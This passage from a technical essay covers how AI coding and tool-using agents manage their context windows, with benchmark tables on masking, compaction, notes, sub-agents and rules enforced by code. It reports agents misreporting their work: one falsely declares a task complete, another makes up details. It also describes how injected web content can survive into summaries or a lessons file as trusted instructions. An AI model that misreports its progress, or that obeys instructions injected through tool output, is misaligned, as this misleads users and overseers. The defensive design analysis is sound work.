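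Coding agents also read the same file into context repeatedly. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 (26%) were repeats. Each repeat added another copy to the context, and earlier copies went out of date as the agent edited the file. An outdated copy is a strong distractor because it closely resembles the current version. It can also cause an edit to fail when the agent tries to replace text that no longer exists.

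CORVUS keeps a list of the files the agent has asked to read. Before each model call, it places the current contents of every listed file at the end of the prompt. Across four models and 573 tasks, this cut input tokens by 9–50% while success rates stayed similar.

### Clearing old tool output

The simplest way to remove text is to replace old tool outputs with a short placeholder and leave the model's reasoning and tool calls in place. Lindenbauer and colleagues call this observation masking. They compared it with summarization by running SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Masking kept the last 10 outputs, while summarization condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the last 10 turns in full. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

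| Model | Nothing removed | Old output masked | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

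Compared with removing nothing, masking cut the cost by half or more in four of the five rows. Compared with summaries, it cost between 25% less and 10% more. It solved about as many problems as summaries did in the first four rows and more in the last.

The last row also shows that removing context can hurt performance. Gemini with reasoning did best when it kept everything. It lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both losses were statistically significant. Mittal's agents also did worse with a shortened history.

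The number of outputs to keep depends on the agent. Keeping ten worked best in SWE-agent but sharply lowered results in OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, until the researchers raised the number to 58. They suggest that OpenHands needs more because it keeps failed attempts in its history, while SWE-agent deletes some of them. A builder therefore has to tune this number for each agent.

In the 25-call session, keeping only the last three outputs cuts the context from 112,640 tokens to 24,640 and raises the system prompt's share from 2.7% to 12.2%. In the earlier attention-head example, the same cut would raise the weight on a 30-token rule with a fixed advantage of 8 from 44% to 78%. Keeping ten outputs, as SWE-agent did, would leave 52,640 tokens and bring the system prompt's share to 5.7%.

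These figures don't measure the agent's behaviour. A model that already followed its rules when the system prompt was 2.7% of the window won't gain from masking, and one that needs the fourth-last output will do worse. The ledger also omits the model's own turns, which masking leaves unchanged. Adding the 19,000 tokens estimated earlier for those turns brings the managed window to 43,640 tokens and the system prompt's share to 6.9%.

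Masking can also cut costs less than it cuts tokens. A server can reuse cached work only up to the first token that has changed, so masking an output makes it reprocess everything after that point. Lindenbauer and colleagues note that some providers charge up to ten times less for cached tokens. At that discount, the session would cost the equivalent of 264,000 full-price input tokens without masking and 321,000 if the program masked one output after every call, even though the masked version sends 62% fewer tokens. The two versions would cost the same at 38 calls, and masking would be cheaper in longer sessions. Clearing several outputs at once, less often, preserves more of the cached work.

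Deleting old tool outputs does the most harm when one of them contains a rule. Gamage's agents read their policy from a file at turn 2. If such a file were the second output in the 25-call session, a program that keeps the last three outputs would delete it when the fifth arrived. Rules therefore need to be in the system prompt or in a message that the program never clears.

It is less clear whether to remove old reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models scored about 3–5 points higher on multi-turn tasks when their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. Those tasks are short, so the benefit might not outweigh the harm from the extra text in a long session.

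### Compaction and what a summary can lose

Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, because the model's own turns keep accumulating. Compaction does stop it. In Claude Code, the session continues from a summary and the five files the agent used most recently. The summary should keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and leave out redundant tool output. Anthropic advises builders to develop the summary prompt using records of complex sessions, first making sure the summary captures everything relevant and only then cutting what is superfluous.

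In tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues, writing summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost, and the summaries made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. But extra turns can be useful. In Xia and colleagues' web searches, agents with summaries worked longer and found more answers.

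Masking and compaction can also work together. In a test on 50 problems, Lindenbauer and colleagues masked old output throughout and summarised only after 43 turns had accumulated. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. When they summarised after 21 turns, as originally scheduled, the combination raised costs.

A system prompt normally survives compaction because the program sends it again in full, but later instructions can be lost. Suppose a user tells the agent at turn 3 to leave the billing tables alone. A summary may list the tables the agent has changed but omit the ban, which would then be missing from the next window. Even if each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given instruction, the instruction has only a 77% chance of surviving five compactions. User messages are usually short, so the program can copy them word for word into the new window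 instead of relying on the model to repeat them.

Summaries can also remove the label showing a statement's source. Suppose an untrusted web page, returned by a tool, states that the customer has approved the deletion of old records, and the model condenses this to "customer approved deletion of old records". The claim is now part of the agent's own account of the session, with no sign that it came from an untrusted source. An injected instruction can likewise remain in the summary after the program has deleted the original page. In the summary prompt, the developer can tell the model to give the source of each claim and omit any instruction found in tool output. These precautions depend on the model following them, so they lower the risk without removing it.

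### Notes outside the window

An agent can write notes to a file and read them back later. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept count of its training steps over thousands of moves, drew maps and recorded which attacks worked. After its context window was reset, it read the notes and carried on.

Notes can also help an agent keep a long running total, which the models tested on StateBench failed to do. If the agent overwrites a note with the current total after each purchase, it later has to read one number instead of adding up dozens. But if it makes a mistake in one update, every later total will be wrong.

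*MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) combines notes with gradual deletion in an agent that runs materials simulations for days. The program protects the system prompt, the original task and the newest messages. It shortens somewhat older tool outputs to their beginning and end, replaces still older ones with placeholders, and removes the oldest messages. The full history stays on disk with a one-line summary of each step, so the agent can look up a step and reload its details. The model writes each summary after the code for that step, because a summary written earlier might describe a plan that the code didn't follow.

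MatClaw also has a file of lessons that both the researcher and the agent can edit. The program copies this file into the system prompt before every step. This keeps useful lessons from getting lost, but it gives the agent's notes the operator's authority. If a hostile web page led the agent to record a false lesson, that lesson would appear in the next call as a trusted instruction. Notes that an agent writes after reading untrusted text should go in a less trusted part of the window.

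### Sub-agents and Context-Folding

A main agent can give part of a task to a sub-agent with its own window. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000–2,000. If five sub-agents each made five of the session's 25 calls and returned 1,500 tokens, the main window would end at 20,140 tokens and the system prompt's share would be 14.9%. The sub-agents would still read all 100,000 tokens of tool output between them, and each would also need instructions and tool schemas. A rule in the main agent's prompt has no effect on a sub-agent unless the program copies it there. Sub-agents' reports can also lose source labels, as any other summary can, and only a quarantined reader whose free text never reaches the main agent avoids this problem.

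Delegation can also fail because the main agent does it badly. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own agent software, which offers sub-agents and compaction. It succeeded on 26.7% of LOCA-bench tasks at 128,000 tokens, compared with 34.0% in their simple loop. Chance could explain that gap, but poor delegation, which appears in the logs, may have contributed. In course-website tasks, the model started many sub-agents to collect quiz and assignment details without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in a context window full of useless reports, and eventually made up some of the details.

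Models can learn to delegate through training. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent two extra actions: "branch", which starts a subtask, and "return", which ends it. After a return, the program deletes the steps in between and keeps only a short message about the outcome. Unlike a typical sub-agent, a branch begins with everything the main agent has read so far.

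They trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising it for filling more than half of the main window, straying from a branch's subtask or making failed tool calls. They then tested it on 150 web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell shows the success rate before and after training.

| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
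|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 327,680 tokens | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summaries | 32,768 tokens | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folding | 32,768 tokens | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

Before training, the folding agent did worse than the one that kept everything. After training, it did better on web research and about equally well on software, with a context window a tenth of the size. The 8-point lead on web research is a difference of 12 questions, so it could be due to chance. Part of it also came from the extra penalties used in training. With the same ordinary training as the other agents, folding scored 56.7% on web research and 56.4% on software, roughly level with keeping everything. A builder who adds these two actions without training the model to use them can expect a smaller window but not better results.

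### The strategies compared on LOCA-bench

Zeng and colleagues tried six strategies on the same tasks, with environments of 128,000 tokens and 75 runs per score. Most imitate features that Anthropic introduced for developers in 2025. With "context awareness", the model receives an update after each tool call on how much of its window is left.

| Strategy | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
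|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool output | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Context awareness | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Notes in memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Programmatic tool calling has the strongest evidence. It raised the success rate of all three models and shortened their runs by 25–46%. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version. DeepSeek's 13-point gain is hard to attribute to chance, but most of the other differences in the table are small enough that they could be due to chance.

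The three strategies that delete or condense text made little difference, but the test gave few opportunities to use them. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the program began to clear or summarise only at 200,000 tokens. Their runs without any strategy averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so in many runs nothing can have been removed. The results don't show how these models would perform with earlier and more frequent clearing.

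Context awareness and notes appeared to help Gemini and GPT-5.2 and to hurt DeepSeek. These strategies rely on the model to use the information or the tool well, so a builder has to retest them after changing models.

### Restating rules at intervals

A program can also repeat the rules during a run. Restating 300 tokens of rules three times adds only 900 tokens, or 0.8% of the unmanaged session. In the managed session, it raises the total from 24,640 to 25,540 tokens, and the system prompt and the copies together then make up 15.3% of the window.

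Repeating the rules probably helps because of where the copy is, not because there are more copies. Liu and colleagues put both copies of a duplicated prompt at the start and gained almost nothing, while repeating the rules at the end of the input clearly helped in the MMMT-IF test. If the program restates the rules after calls 7, 13 and 19 and removes nothing, the latest copy is about 24,000 tokens from the end of the session, compared with about 110,000 for the system prompt. Clearing old output reduces this advantage because it brings the system prompt to within about 22,000 tokens of the end.

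This evidence does not establish a general interval for restating rules. For Mistral Large 3, the confidence interval for Gamage's "safe turn depth" is so wide that it implies anywhere from one to four restatements in a 25-turn session. The estimate also comes from a curve of how compliance declined after the rules first appeared, and a copy inserted later may not stay effective as long. In SEQUOR's conversations, a replacement rule lost its effect faster than the original had.

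To decide how often to repeat a rule, a builder can place a copy of it at several distances from the final request, such as 0, 4,000, 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, and measure compliance at each distance while keeping the rest of the history the same. The interval between copies should be shorter than the distance at which compliance drops below the minimum for that rule.

Reminders triggered by events may work better than reminders on a fixed schedule. The program could restate the rule about outside recipients whenever the agent starts to draft an email, so that the rule appears close to the action it governs. It should add the reminder as an operator or user message, since a model trained to distrust tool output may ignore a rule that appears there. Adding the reminder at the end of the history also leaves the earlier cached text intact.

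An agent can restate its own goals too. MatClaw's model begins every step by stating its place in the plan, such as the third step of the second iteration. Zhang and Yakobson added this so the agent wouldn't lose track after the program deletes earlier messages. But an agent that misstates its goal once may copy the mistake into later steps.

Repetition also has little power against a hostile instruction, as the undefended model in LongPIBench showed.

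### Rules enforced by code

The program can enforce some rules without relying on the model. If an agent must never email customers, the program can check every recipient before sending a message, or give the agent no email tool. To enforce a $500 spending limit, it can keep a running total and check it before each purchase. If bullet points aren't allowed, it can send back any response that contains one for correction. These controls don't read the context window, so the amount of text in it doesn't affect them.

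Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, propose four questions for deciding whether a rule can move from the prompt to code:

- Can a program decide whether the agent has followed the rule? It can count files but can't judge whether a report is tactful.
- Is there lasting evidence, such as a file or a log of tool calls? A rule about how the model should reason may leave none.
- Is there a definite moment for the check, such as the end of a stage?
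- Would the prompt lose anything else if the builder deleted the sentence? Some rules also explain how to do the task.

In one Toolathlon task, for example, the agent had to analyse popular songs of the 1940s and create one sheet for each year. After 66 turns, Grok-Code-Fast-1 had finished only the sheet for 1940, but it declared the task complete and suggested that the user repeat the same steps for the other nine years. A program could have counted the sheets in the workbook before accepting that claim. The instruction would still have to stay in the prompt, because the agent needs to know what to make.

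The check must inspect the workbook itself, not the agent's report of its progress. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the official progress record in a file the agent doesn't control, and a separate program inspects the results on disk before the next stage can start. Each stage also uses a fresh agent given only that stage's instructions and tools, which keeps its context short.

They prove that compliance with such a check is 100% at any context length, which follows from the design because the program can't continue until the check succeeds. They also claim that compliance with rules in a prompt decays exponentially as the context grows. That claim comes from a theoretical model and doesn't match the varied results of the tests described earlier, in which some models kept every rule to the end.

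A check guarantees only what it inspects. An agent could pass a check for ten sheets by creating all ten and filling nine with invented figures. A ban on the email tool doesn't stop an agent that can also send mail from a command line, so the program has to control every route to the forbidden action. Sometimes the right answer isn't known in advance. In another Toolathlon task, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 91 of 116 expected entries, and a program could have detected the gap only by finding all the entries itself.

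Each blocked action adds an error message to the context window, and an agent that doesn't know why it was blocked may retry many times. A short version of the rule should stay in the prompt, and the error message should include what the agent may do instead. The program should also limit attempts and hand the task to a person when the agent reaches the limit.
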